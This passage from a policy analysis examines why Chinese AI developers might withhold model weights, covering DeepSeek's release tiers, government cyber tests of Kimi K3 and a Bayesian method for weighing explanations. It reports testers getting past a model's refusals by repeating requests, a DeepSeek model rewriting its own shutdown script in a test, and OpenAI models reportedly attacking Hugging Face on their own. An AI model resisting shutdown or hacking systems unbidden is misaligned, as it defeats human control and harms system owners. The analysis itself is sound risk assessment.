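Z.ai is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that military interest leads to closure. It had been on the Entity List for well over a year, and the reported visits continued until August 2026. Yet the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees behind the November report, says that the US standards agency NIST identified Z.ai's latest open model as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. In September, an American developer had reported that the model could build complete software exploits at about the level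 of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. The model was an obvious choice if the Cyberspace Force had wanted to reserve a Chinese model for itself. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company's founder had argued publicly in July that security comes from openness.

A state laboratory could secretly train a separate model while Moonshot and DeepSeek went on publishing theirs, so continued releases would not prove that no secret programme exists. The laboratory's main difficulty would be getting enough chips, which are scarce. A model as capable as Kimi K3 might need about 20,000, the number Moonshot reportedly used. A smaller model for one task, such as analysing satellite images, would be much easier to hide. The public record is therefore some evidence against a secret frontier model, but almost none against secret specialised models.

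### When secrecy would still help

The military would have the best reason to want a model withheld if the model was unusually good at finding unknown software flaws. An intelligence service can exploit such a flaw only until someone fixes it. Once the weights are public, defenders abroad can run the same model on their own software, find many of the same flaws and fix them. Publication would therefore reduce the service's advantage, even if it kept its copy of the model.

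Selling API access would also use up the advantage of a model's hacking ability, because foreign defenders could buy the service. A government that wanted to protect that advantage would have to keep the whole model off the market or remove the hacking ability from the public version. In the second case, companies could continue to publish weights, and outsiders would see no halt in releases.

An adversary can also study published weights for weaknesses. With the weights, American researchers can calculate which small changes to an image or text would make the model fail, and can test millions of inputs without anyone in China noticing. Through an API, they would have to work by trial and error, and the developer could log their attempts. An attack that works on a public model often works on versions derived from it, so the PLA takes a risk whenever it bases a targeting or command system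 on public weights.

This could be a serious reason to keep a model secret if it helped select targets. But the military could get most of the protection by training its own model or heavily altering a public one. Stopping every company's releases would be a disproportionate way to protect a few systems. American laboratories would also keep the copies of Qwen and DeepSeek they already have, which would still help them study any military system built on those versions.

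To hide how far a programme has advanced, a developer would have to withhold the model entirely, not just its weights, because anyone with API access could measure what it can do. The state might want this if it feared that a strong Chinese result would lead Washington to tighten its controls on chips. But releasing nothing could also give the programme away, as in the case of Flyorov's letter, because rivals may notice when a productive laboratory goes quiet. The developer could hide its progress better by continuing to release respectable models while keeping its best one secret.

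Intelligence services could also want weights withheld so that they could collect foreign users' data. If foreigners could no longer download the best Chinese models, some would use the developers' online services instead, and Chinese agencies could then demand the text those users sent. But the customers with the most valuable secrets are the least likely to accept this. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran its customised Qwen models on computers in the United States. Companies that care about where their data goes would probably keep an older open model or switch to an American one.

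### Signs of military direction

If the state had redirected a developer towards secret work, the clearest sign would be a strong model that outsiders knew about but the public could not use. A leak, a patent or a passing reference in a research paper might reveal such a model. A closed model on general sale fits this explanation poorly, since foreign governments can test it and foreign companies can use it.

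Research papers would probably stop as well, and the subjects that disappeared first could suggest the reason. A company protecting its revenue might keep quiet about its training methods in general. Under military direction, papers on software flaws, targeting or the control of many agents would be more likely to disappear first, along with the names of the people who wrote them. Some of those researchers might reappear at defence institutes. Others might stop publishing, which is harder to distinguish from a move to a company with stricter rules on publishing.

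A developer that reserved its models for military or intelligence use would also have to shift computing capacity to that use. It might then launch fewer products despite obtaining thousands of new chips, or ration its paying customers while its data centres grew. Moonshot's pause in sign-ups at K3's launch does not count as evidence of such a shift, because strong demand explains it well enough.

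Military contracts are an ambiguous sign of why a developer stopped publishing weights. Classified awards do not appear in the public notices that CSET and Jamestown study, so a developer might disappear from those notices even as its military work increased. A halt for some other reason could also lead to more military contracts, because PLA units that now download Kimi or DeepSeek for free would have to approach the companies to get the next version. An analyst who found those contracts could easily mistake a result of the halt for its cause.

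The models that Alibaba and Z.ai closed in November 2026 are not reserved for military or intelligence use, because paying customers can use both. The closest publicly known case is Moonshot's unreleased version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was trained on data that still included cyberattack material. But Moonshot published that version's hacking score, which a company keeping a model secret for military use would have had strong reason to withhold.

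## Withholding because a model is judged dangerous

A developer might also stop publishing weights because its own tests convinced it that a new model could help attackers or resist human control. Outsiders could only guess whether a leading Chinese company would do this until 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a policy under which it could sell online access to its most capable models while keeping their weights private. DeepSeek had shown less interest than Moonshot or Alibaba in charging for open models, so a safety reason would be easier to believe from DeepSeek.

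The case for withholding weights is strongest for models that are good at hacking. If a Chinese laboratory published the weights of a model that can find unknown flaws in common software and turn them into working attacks with little expert help, criminals anywhere could use it against banks and hospitals, including Chinese ones. The company and China would probably both be blamed for the damage. Webster compares this with the recriminations China faced over Covid. A developer could withhold the weights without an order from Beijing, and if it didn't, an official who saw the test results would have good reason to step in. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might "make the same calculation as the US" about such models.

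Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have stayed within a few months of one another in capability, so if they tested for similar dangers, they could all stop publishing within a few months without having agreed to. A shared danger could explain either one company stopping or all of them stopping suddenly, while financial motives are a good explanation only for the first.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

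A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

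DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, mostly in reverse engineering. The institute's testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times, and did not need to alter the model's weights.

The same problem applies to models that resist control. In late November, the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI reported on a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the rate as 12% with the provider's filters running and 40% without them. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters. Rewriting a script in a test is very different from escaping onto the internet, but the result shows how much a hosted model's behaviour can depend on filters that the developer doesn't publish.

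Open weights also help defenders. In July, OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. The attacking models were closed, so keeping weights private does not prevent every loss of control.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

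The best-known example of a company withholding a model because it judged it dangerous is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave access only to organisations it trusted, so that they could fix their software before others had similar tools. Webster writes that Anthropic had used the model to find long-standing flaws, some of them in the operating system OpenBSD, and later developed a less capable version for the public. Shen also mentions warnings about biological weapons.

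UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. It is less clear how much Mythos Preview would have helped an ordinary attacker. Webster points out that Anthropic's discoveries also depended on skilled security staff and a great deal of computing power, which few attackers have.

Anthropic had never planned to publish the weights of Mythos, and it decided that even a monitored service was too risky for the general public. A Chinese company that reached the same conclusion would withhold public API access as well as the weights. If it withheld only the weights, it would be judging the model safe enough to offer as long as the company could monitor and block users.

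### What Chinese companies had promised

Early Chinese promises on AI safety were fairly general. In May 2024 Zhipu, now Z.ai, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their systems and support safety research, but did not name a level of danger at which they would refuse to release a model.

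The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, was more specific in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework has "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which a risk is unacceptable. At the same time, the laboratory tested a range of recent models and found that none had crossed a red line.

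DeepSeek used version 2.0 of this framework for its December policy. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), version 2.0 has five kinds of red line, which take account of where a model operates, who might misuse it and what it would let them do. For example, a model that can write attack code is less worrying on an isolated server than in the hands of a criminal gang with access to a hospital's network.

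DeepSeek had also published safety tests earlier, in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It compared the model's answers with and without an external filter, and acknowledged that outsiders could fine-tune a public model to weaken its protections. The tests mainly covered harmful answers, so they provide little evidence of whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack, which is now the more pressing question.

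### DeepSeek's release tiers

The December policy treats online services and published weights as two separate decisions, so a model that DeepSeek approves for its API does not automatically qualify for download. The company considers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological weapons;
- manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers;
- loss of human control.

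DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models separately in each area, such as hacking, instead of using an overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre general scores could therefore still face the strictest rules because of its hacking ability.

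| Tier in a risk area | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a documented safety margin below the red lines |

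If DeepSeek wants to open a model, it must first test the model without the filters that protect its online service. For an L2 model, it must also consider releasing the weights in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek also looks at how a model tends to behave, distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that is inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This helps in judging whether a model might escape human control by itself, but it offers less reassurance about misuse, because someone with the weights can retrain a well-behaved model.

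L3 is the clearest threshold that any leading Chinese developer has published for withholding weights. But it depends on what other companies have released, so a model's level can drop even though the model is as dangerous as before. Suppose the best open model can exploit 60% of a set of software flaws and the best closed model 80%. A new DeepSeek model that exploits 82% is L3, and the company keeps its weights private. Three months later, Moonshot publishes a model that exploits 84%. DeepSeek's model is now L1 for hacking and needs only an ordinary assessment.

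This makes some sense, because if attackers can already download a better tool, publishing a weaker one adds little risk beyond what existing models and tools make possible. But it also lets the least cautious company set the limit for the others. Moonshot's stated limit is looser than DeepSeek's. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, this would allow Moonshot to publish a model exactly as good at hacking as the best closed one, whereas DeepSeek would put the same model in L3.

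It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's policy is in force. 观察者网 noticed on 4 December, a day after publication, that the document had disappeared from the company's website, and relied on copies readers had saved. It gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek might have wanted to correct the text or might have published it too early, or somebody in government might have objected.

### Models that companies changed before release

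No Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused outright to release a finished model for stated safety reasons. So far, companies have tried to make their models worse at hacking before publishing them.

Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. These precautions had a fairly small effect. On Moonshot's own test, the share of flaws that the model failed to exploit rose from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro was still much better at hacking than K3. Much of a model's hacking ability is probably ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

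Tencent went further with its Hy4 model, launched on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material in training to "defensive" content. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, which relays more of the Reuters story, says Tencent left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, and trained the model to find software flaws and help fix them. The company's security staff found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking and concluded that it would not make harmful biological experiments much easier.

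Tencent's distinction has limits, because an attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it. The company still published the weights despite its precautions. Tencent (2026) promised the weights and a safety document "in the coming days", and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) confirmed that the weights came out on 20 November. The 16-day wait was slightly longer than usual for a Chinese release.

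Z.ai's GLM-5.4 comes closest to being withheld for safety, since the company promised to release the weights only after "safety hardening". The delay so far is less than two weeks, and Z.ai has not explained which danger it is trying to reduce. According to 观察者网, Alibaba has also announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of its advanced models because of the risks of open release. This is some evidence that Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max for safety reasons, but it could equally mean that the company is preparing to publish more models.

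### The US–UK test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the fullest government test of a leading open Chinese model's hacking ability. They tested Kimi K3 after its launch but before its developer published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

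The first part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and must build an attack that exploits it. Models earn partial credit for progress, such as reaching the faulty code or crashing the program. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

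The second part used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
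| Step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The two best American models managed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it initial access and told it to. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A real company would also be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes, the test did not penalize commands that would have set off security alerts.

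In another way, the comparison makes K3 look less dangerous than it was. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to see the most those models could do, but ordinary customers can't switch them off. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might well have preferred K3 to a better American model that refused to help.

The results gave Beijing little reason to block K3, which trailed the best American models by a wide margin, but they are a poor guide to K3's successors. UK AISI and CAISI do not appear to have published a similar test of K3.1 Pro, which did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own test. In September, an American developer put Z.ai's latest open model at about the level of Mythos Preview. If that assessment was right, Beijing did not stop Z.ai from publishing weights with something close to Mythos's hacking ability within half a year of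 Anthropic's announcement.

### Why Beijing has not acted

Webster expected Chinese officials to restrict open releases only if they saw a security risk that they could not reduce by other means and that outweighed the economic and diplomatic benefits. He gave several reasons why a model as capable as Mythos might not lead them to do so.

One argument against withholding is that China was already vulnerable. The United States and other capable states can spy on or sabotage Chinese networks without an open Chinese model, and Washington could use Mythos. Publishing a similar model would therefore do little to strengthen China's most powerful adversary, and Chinese defenders are surely using whatever AI tools they have to protect the most important systems. The argument is weaker when the attackers are criminals, who have fewer alternatives than the US government, or when the target is a provincial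 hospital that nobody is helping to defend.

Webster also argues that an attacker needs skill, computing power and a reason to target China as well as a model, and may already be able to do as much harm with existing tools. To withhold a model on these grounds, officials would have to believe that some group had everything it needed for an attack except a good enough model.

Recent tests weaken the part of this argument that depends on computing power. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others, but at that price an attacker can afford many failures. Finding new flaws in well-defended software still takes much more money and skill, as the Mythos work did.

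Officials could also choose something milder than closure, such as telling developers to leave dangerous information out of the training data or to train models to refuse certain requests. Webster makes this point about biological and chemical weapons, where a demonstration that AI had helped somebody design a dangerous new pathogen, even safely in a laboratory, could quickly change leaders' minds. Removing data is more useful for open weights, because users can undo refusal training. Moonshot and Tencent have already taken this approach with hacking. MOFCOM's draft, which cited preventing misuse as one of its aims, would allow open releases to continue with a licence.

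Webster's last reason is that China is behind the United States in AI. Chinese experts told him that American companies would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release or demand changes to it. He assumed a lag of about six months. Estimates of the lag in general ability are now three to four months, so officials would have less time to understand a new danger and agree on a response.

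The warning is also less useful to Chinese defenders than to American ones. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected American organisations, which could use it to find and fix their own flaws. A Chinese bank knew the tool existed but could not use it, and would have to rely on Chinese models for the same work. Beijing therefore has a defensive reason to keep strong models available at home, though not necessarily to publish their weights.

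If investigators traced a damaging attack to a Chinese open model, officials might stop the most advanced releases within days, as Webster acknowledges, but still allow companies to publish weaker models.

### When a safety claim also pays

A company that cites safety when it withholds weights may also earn more by withholding them. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model that fails the L3 test can still be sold through the API, and customers can't get it from any other host. A company that closed its best model to make money would want the same arrangement. Programmers would also resent the safety explanation less than an admission that the company wanted to charge them.

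Outsiders could not easily check which reason had led a developer to withhold a model. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of a model's safety margin. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, product and operations as well as safety and law. Model testers must be independent of the staff who manage releases, which should help, but the committee still includes people with a stake in sales. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety and profit conflict.

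A developer that says its model is too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, which is good advertising. In late November, 刘's employer, the financial news outlet Yicai, asked in a headline about OpenAI and Anthropic whether such claims were a warning or marketing.

Commercial pressure can also favor release. A start-up that depends on open releases to attract users has a reason to judge its model safe, or to choose tests on which it looks safe. If such a company withholds a model as too dangerous, it gives up a way to attract users, so its claim deserves more belief than the same claim from a large cloud provider.

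The way the company runs its API would help show whether its stated reason was sincere. If it withheld the weights because of the risk of hacking but let any customer use the API to build attacks, it would have gained little safety. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 helped with attacks while Moonshot still controlled the only copy. A company that was truly worried would add filters, monitor for suspicious use and perhaps check customers' identities, even though it would lose some business with each measure.

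### Signs of a safety halt

A developer that stopped publishing weights because it judged a model dangerous would probably publish some evidence. It might name the kind of risk, give test scores with and without safeguards, or let an outside body such as Concordia AI repeat the tests. It could share this evidence without revealing how to carry out an attack, as Moonshot did when it published the score of the version it held back. DeepSeek's policy requires the documentation of each model it releases to explain the risks it assessed and why it decided to publish. A similar explanation for a model it held back would be natural, although the policy does not appear to require one.

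If a company withheld a model's weights because the model could be used for hacking, it would have good reason to give defenders access first. Chinese banks, power companies and software makers might get private access, perhaps through a government programme. Foreign organisations might get it too, since flaws in widely used software affect everyone, but an American company would be wary of showing its code to a Chinese one. If only Chinese firms got access, that would be weaker evidence that hacking was the reason, because a state that wanted to keep the technology at home would do the same.

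A developer that withheld models for safety reasons would still publish smaller ones unless they were unusually good at something dangerous. TechNode reported on 4 December that Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, one of the smaller models it had promised. That fits a safety explanation for the closure of Qwen4-Max and a commercial one equally well. A better sign of a safety motive would be a company withholding a small model specialised in hacking or biology while publishing a much larger general one, since neither the desire for revenue nor the size limits in MOFCOM's draft would explain that choice.

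A company might also publish withheld weights after a few months. It would have less reason to keep them private once it had removed the dangerous ability or a rival had published an equally capable model. Under DeepSeek's tiers, the release could happen automatically as other companies' models improved.

Z.ai's decision on GLM-5.4 will be an early test. Its promise of "safety hardening" will look sincere if it publishes the weights and explains what it changed and how the changes affected the model's scores, but will look more like an excuse if it keeps selling access for months without an explanation.

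## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

Under all five explanations, the first thing an observer would see is that a Chinese company has a new model and has not published its weights. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) compared this kind of evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but is little help in deciding which illness it is. An official who wants to know why Chinese developers have stopped publishing weights needs evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

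### Comparing explanations side by side

Heuer wrote the articles the book is based on for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He thought most analysts picked the answer that seemed most likely and then checked whether the evidence fitted it. The evidence usually did fit, because most of it would have fitted other answers too.

His alternative, which he called the analysis of competing hypotheses, starts with a list of every reasonable explanation. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* tells the analyst to draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and to fill it in one row at a time. The analyst deletes any row of evidence that fits every explanation equally well, however striking the evidence seemed. The analyst then reads down each column, looking mainly for evidence against that explanation, and finally checks whether the conclusion depends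 on one or two items that could be wrong.

The US National Academies describe this as perhaps the best-known structured technique in intelligence analysis. Dhami et al. (2019) say it is meant to help analysts avoid confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what they already believe. They cite the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of intelligence failure.

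In its simplest form, the method ranks explanations by how many pieces of evidence count against them. Heuer admitted that this ranking was rough, because some evidence matters much more than the rest. He suggested that an analyst could instead write a probability in each cell, by asking how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, then combines those figures:

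P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ sum of P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) over all the explanations

P(H) is the probability of an explanation before seeing the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. The result, P(H | E), is the explanation's new probability. The division only makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

### A worked example with invented figures

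Suppose an official hears in 2027 that Chinese developers are withholding weights, but doesn't know which developers or since when. The figures in this example are invented to show how the method works. The official starts by giving a 55% probability to revenue as the explanation, 10% to pressure from the CAC, 20% to export control, 5% to military or intelligence use and 10% to a judgement of danger.

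The official then learns that all the leading laboratories stopped within a few weeks of one another. This timing would be surprising if revenue were the reason, because the companies' finances differ, so its likelihood under that explanation is only 0.05. An export rule with a fixed starting date could easily produce it, so its likelihood under that explanation is 0.6. These likelihoods don't have to add up to one, because each assumes a different explanation.

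| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of a joint stop | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 55% | 0.05 | 0.0275 | 13% |
| CAC pressure | 10% | 0.4 | 0.0400 | 18% |
| Export control | 20% | 0.6 | 0.1200 | 55% |
| Military or intelligence use | 5% | 0.4 | 0.0200 | 9% |
| Danger | 10% | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.2175, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of the export control explanation has risen from 20% to 55%, mainly because a joint stop is 12 times as likely under it as under the revenue explanation (a likelihood ratio of 12). The probability of the military explanation has nearly doubled but is still low because it started so low.

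Next the official finds that foreigners can still buy API access to the new models.

| Explanation | Probability before | Likelihood of continued API access | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13% | 0.95 | 16% |
| CAC pressure | 18% | 0.6 | 15% |
| Export control | 55% | 0.85 | 62% |
| Military or intelligence use | 9% | 0.3 | 4% |
| Danger | 5% | 0.7 | 4% |

Continued sales of model access abroad would barely distinguish a commercial motive from export control. MOFCOM's October draft leaves API access unrestricted, so such sales are nearly as likely under export control as under the revenue explanation. Only the military explanation would become much less likely, since a model reserved for military use would probably not be on sale.

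If the draft had also restricted online access, the likelihood of continued access under export control might be 0.2 instead of 0.85. The same observation would then cut the probability of the export-control explanation from 55% to about 28%, slightly below the revenue explanation at 30%. The official therefore has to read the rule before deciding how much weight to give the observation, and read it again if the final version differs.

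Officials with other starting views would reach different results from the same two observations:

| Starting probabilities (revenue, CAC, export, military, danger) | Revenue | CAC | Export control | Military | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 10, 20, 5, 10 | 16% | 15% | 62% | 4% | 4% |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5% | 24% | 52% | 12% | 7% |
| 80, 5, 8, 2, 5 | 39% | 12% | 42% | 2% | 4% |
| 20, 10, 20, 40, 10 | 5% | 13% | 54% | 25% | 4% |

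Export control is the most likely explanation in every row, but an official in the third row would consider revenue almost as likely. An official who initially suspected the military would still give that explanation a one in four chance. Two officials could therefore accept the same evidence and likelihoods and still disagree about what to do.

The conclusion depends even more on the figure of 0.05. Suppose the US government had banned payments to Chinese developers a month before the halt. All the companies would have lost royalties at once, so a joint stop for commercial reasons might have a likelihood of 0.4 instead of 0.05. With the original starting figures and continued API access, the revenue explanation would then have a probability of 60% and the export-control explanation 29%. Before trusting the first answer, the official should look for anything that could have hurt every company's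 finances at the same time.

Counting the same evidence twice would also distort the result. If five newspapers repeat one Reuters report, they add almost nothing to it. Similarly, a company that keeps its small models open will usually leave its old ones online too, so observing both adds little to observing one. Suppose each fact alone is three times as likely under the revenue explanation as under CAC pressure. An official who treated them as independent would multiply the odds in favor of the revenue explanation by nine, although the right factor might be little more than three.

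### Evidence that is costly to fake

A Chinese company or ministry may want foreigners to believe a particular explanation. The political scientist Robert Jervis addressed this problem in a 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals, which a government can easily send whether or not they are true, from indices. An index is behaviour that is hard to fake, either because faking it would require too much sacrifice or because it is too closely tied to what the government really is.

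A company's public statement that its model is unsafe is a signal. If the company also turns away paying customers who want to use the model for hacking, it loses money, so its behaviour is closer to an index. But even behaviour that hurts the company can fit several explanations. Moonshot would give up a great deal by ending open releases, so if it stopped, we could infer that it had a strong reason, but not what it was.

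The table below lists what an outsider should expect to see under each explanation. These are tendencies, and a determined government could depart from any of them.

| Indicator | Revenue | CAC pressure | Export control | Military or intelligence use | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing across firms | Months apart | Close to a rule or campaign | Close to a rule's start, or at each firm's next large release | Only firms involved, unless the state orders all to stop | When each firm's model reaches a risk level |
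| Foreign API access | Continues | Probably continues | Continues under the October draft | Ends for reserved models | Continues with checks, or only for trusted users |
| Smaller models | Open | May close too | Open below the thresholds | Mostly open | Open unless unusually dangerous |
| Research papers | Fewer on training methods | Little change | Fewer on listed technologies | Gaps in military subjects | Safety work continues without attack details |
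| Licence filings or refusals | No refusals | CAC filings delayed | MOFCOM refusals or long waits | Nothing public, or a refusal on defence grounds | No refusals needed |
| Published safety tests | Optional | Mostly about content | Not needed | Unlikely | Likely, naming the risk |
| Staff and computing | More for sales and hosting | More for content review | Tighter limits on travel and transfers abroad | More for work with no visible product | More for testing and security |
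| Stated reason | Cost or product strategy | Content, data or filing | A rule, or national security | Any cover story | A specific danger |

These indicators also differ in how easily outsiders can observe them and how easily somebody could fake them.

| Indicator | How observable | How easily faked |
|---|---|---|
| Timing across firms | High: launch and release dates are public | Hard: several firms would have to give up releases |
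| Foreign API access | High: testers can buy access in several countries | Fairly hard, though a firm could sell a weaker version |
| Smaller models | High | Fairly easy: small models cost little to give away |
| Research papers | High, but a gap takes months to notice | Fairly easy: firms can publish harmless papers |
| Licence filings or refusals | Low: firms file them privately | Easy to reveal selectively |
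| Published safety tests | High if the firm publishes them | Moderate: outsiders can repeat some through the API |
| Staff and computing | Low to moderate | Hard on a large scale |
| Stated reason | High | Very easy |

Timing is the best place to start because it is public and hard to fake. Companies can respond to the same cause weeks apart, so an analyst who looked only for identical dates could miss the connection. In response to the CAC's rule on humanlike AI, Tencent acted in June, China Money Network dates the first part of Qwen's shutdown to 10 July, and ByteDance waited until the rule took effect on 15 July.

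Licence filings would reveal more than timing if outsiders could see them. MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) currently requires exporters to register the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The form suits a sale to one foreign customer better than a free release to everyone. Companies submit it through the ministry's online system, and the public knows about the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations only because an account linked to state television announced them. A government that wants to look open can publicise registrations without disclosing refusals.

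If news of a refusal did get out, the grounds would matter as much as the decision. A refusal under the draft's ban on exporting agents for defence or core government work would make the military explanation more likely. A refusal because a model had more than 2 trillion parameters would favour ordinary technology protection. But a ministry that wanted to hide a military interest could cite the parameter count, since most of the largest models would exceed the limit.

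Large shifts of staff and computing power are hard to hide, but they usually become visible late and often have ordinary explanations. A developer might, for example, be using new chips to train a model that comes out next year.

A company's stated reason for stopping deserves the least weight on its own. Heuer's chapter gives a made-up example about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In the example, Saddam Hussein's statement that he would not retaliate has no value as evidence, because he might have made it whatever he planned. A Chinese company's vague appeal to "safety" would have similarly little value. A detailed reason is more useful because outsiders can check some of the details.

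The table should also include missing evidence. Heuer cites the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is that a dog did not bark. If developers stopped publishing new weights but left all the old ones online, that would count against the explanation that there is a campaign to keep AI away from ordinary Chinese users. The lack of any trace of a secret military programme would count for much less. If such a programme had only a 10% chance of leaving a public trace, finding none would lower its probability from 5% to about 4.5%.

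If the companies stop together but keep offering API access, the draft's size limit could help separate export control from the remaining explanations. Suppose several companies began publishing models that had just under 2 trillion parameters and ranked outside the global top ten, and kept everything larger closed. This would favor export control, because a company trying to earn revenue has no obvious reason to stop at that size. If the pattern were eight times as likely under export control as under any other explanation, it would raise the probability of export control from 62% to about 93%.

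### Testing the table on Alibaba

Alibaba withheld its leading Qwen models in the spring of 2026, published one in August and withheld the next in November. These decisions are the closest thing to a real test of the method, although nobody outside the company knows which explanation is correct.

In the spring, the indicators mostly favoured the revenue explanation. Several rivals published strong models within weeks of Alibaba keeping its model closed, and Alibaba continued to sell access to its own. A sixth explanation is that Alibaba's practice changed less than it appeared to. Alibaba had never published a model from its Max line, so keeping another one closed required no new cause.

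In late July, an official might reasonably have thought revenue and a state restriction equally likely as reasons for the spring closure, because Reuters had named Alibaba in the talks on restricting foreign access. Alibaba then promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max, and released it with a charge for large hosts. The official might put the chance of an open release with such a charge at 30% if the spring closure had been about revenue and 5% if the state had required it. The probability that revenue was the reason would then rise from 50% to 86%.

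That calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the state wanted a closure in the spring and changed its mind in July, perhaps because of Xi's speech on openness. The release is strong evidence that no restriction applied in August, but weaker evidence that none applied in April.

Alibaba kept publishing smaller models throughout. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) reported that the company published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash on 26 August, and it published a small Qwen4 model in early December. These releases count against a broad effort by the CAC to keep models off private computers. They do little to show whether revenue, export control or danger explains why developers would withhold frontier weights, since developers would probably keep publishing small models in all three cases.

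Prices fit the commercial explanation less well. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that Qwen3.8-Max cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens overseas. The closed Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50, according to Stan, even though no other company can host it at a lower price. A company that closes a model to earn more might be expected to charge more. But Alibaba still had to compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it may have wanted more cloud customers rather than a higher margin on each token.

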